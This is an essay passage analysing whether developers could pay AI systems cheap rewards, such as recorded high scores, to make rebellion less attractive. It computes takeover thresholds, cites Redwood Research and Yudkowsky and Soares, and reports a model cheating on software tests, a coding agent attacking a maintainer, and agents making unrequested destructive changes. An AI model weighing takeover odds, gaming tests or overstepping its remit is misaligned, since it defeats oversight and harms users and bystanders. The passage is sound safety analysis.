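Training might also produce some satiable preferences by accident. An essay from Redwood Research suggests that an AI may come to care about getting a high score on each task, whether or not the score affects the model that people go on using. Developers could satisfy that want at almost no expense by recording a high score, and the essay proposes that they do so as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. It compares such wants to hunger, which is not an especially noble motive but is compatible with being a good person as long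 as people can eat without stealing.

To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI real choices on real tasks. They look for a payment that the AI likes as much as a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with some neutral outcome the other 1% of the time. Set the value of that cheap thing at 1 and the value of getting caught at 0. If the AI is confident to degree c that the developers will pay, cooperation is worth 0.99c. A bid for control that succeeds with probability p is worth p. So the AI rebels only if

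p > 0.99c

With c = 0.9, the AI rebels only if it is about 89% sure of success. If it half believes the developers, that threshold falls to about 50%. An AI that gets no payment and expects a value of 0.2 from ordinary work would rebel at any chance of success above 20%.

The proposal requires that giving the AI what it wants doesn't make it much less useful or leave it driven mainly by more ambitious goals. The want must also actually be easy to satisfy. A high score is easy to give, but it won't satisfy an AI that wants it as a step towards long-term power. Redwood Research regards preventing unintended wants as the first line of defence and doesn't expect satisfying them to restrain an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity.

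Yudkowsky and Soares have an objection that applies here: "the sum of an unsatisfied preference and a satisfied preference is unsatisfied". On If Anyone Builds It, they present this as a simplification of their deeper argument about simple ways of planning. Suppose 90% of an AI's utility comes from its score and 10% from an ambition that only a takeover could fulfil. After the payment it has 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and a successful takeover would give it 1, so it still wants more. But it loses the 0.891 if the takeover fails, so it needs to be more than 89.1% sure of success for an attempt to be worthwhile.

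The objection is much stronger if the ambition has no upper limit. If fulfilling it were worth 1,000 instead of 1, a takeover would bring 0.9 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9, and the AI would rebel even if its chance of success were only 0.9%. The objection also holds whenever the AI can pursue its ambition without risk of getting caught. Its payment is then safe whatever it does, so the ambitious 10% alone determines its choice. Redwood Research makes this point itself, with the example of a regime that feeds its opponents and so gives them more time to organise a rebellion.

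Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. The essay describes a trial of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, which was offered a choice between a certain $50 for charity, with $5 more for doing the task well, and a 90% chance of some other cheap thing. The model mostly denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose the donation. This is hard to interpret because a model might deny having such preferences either because it has none or because it expects its developers to disapprove of them.

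Being satisfied could make an AI's work better or worse. A satisfied AI might give up after its code fails a test for the tenth time, because it has little left to gain. But it may also do more honest work where nobody can check the result, because it isn't worrying about its score. An AI that still wants more reward may be obedient while its trainers control the reward, but less so once it finds another way to get it.

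If the payments made an AI lazier, developers could train it to work hard again. Redwood Research thinks this may succeed, but warns that the AI could get used to its payments and stop finding them satisfying. Training might have to make success matter more to the AI than keeping a safe payment, which would remove the restraint the payments were meant to provide. Yudkowsky and Soares predict something close to this for any useful AI.

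### What buyers pay for

Commercial pressure may decide whether companies train AIs for restraint before the technical questions are resolved. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies not to train for laziness, because hard-working agents such as OpenAI's o1 (an early model that reasoned at length before answering) make more money. According to If Anyone Builds It, when some AIs acted a bit lazy, the companies retrained them to push harder. The website also argues that the more difficult the task, the harder it is to separate useful work from sheer perseverance.

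Perseverance can lead to cheating. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Anthropic research on patterns inside a language model that correspond to emotions. A pattern associated with desperation helped cause the model to cheat after it had repeatedly failed a set of software tests. A model readier to report failure might have cheated less, but a buyer comparing the two would see only that it passed fewer tests.

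Buyers don't want unlimited effort, though. They pay for computation, which is why developers already offer effort settings and penalise long reasoning. They also have to review and undo changes they never asked for. Here is an invented comparison for a task worth $100:

| | Persistent agent | Lazy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing the task | 80% | 60% |
| Price of computation | $5 | $1 |
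| Chance of an unrequested change | 10% | 0% |
| Average value before any damage | $75 | $59 |

The buyer prefers the persistent agent unless an unrequested change does more than $160 of damage, since 10% of $160 is the $16 difference between the two agents. A stray file edit usually does less damage than that, but deleting a customer database does far more. We therefore expect firms that handle valuable data to pay for restraint before hobbyists do.

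The best product for most buyers would be an agent that works hard on what they asked for and leaves everything else alone, so companies have a good commercial reason to try to build one. But these two goals can conflict in training, because a bug and a locked file are both obstacles between the agent and its reward. An agent that has learned to get past every bug needs some further reason to leave a locked file alone, and the graders have to provide it.

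Buyers also have little reason to pay for preventing damage to other people. The maintainer whom the coding agent attacked was not its customer, and the harm to him would not appear in the table. Unless the law or bad publicity makes such damage expensive for the buyer or the developer, the market will tend to produce agents that are more careful with their own users' files than with everyone else's.
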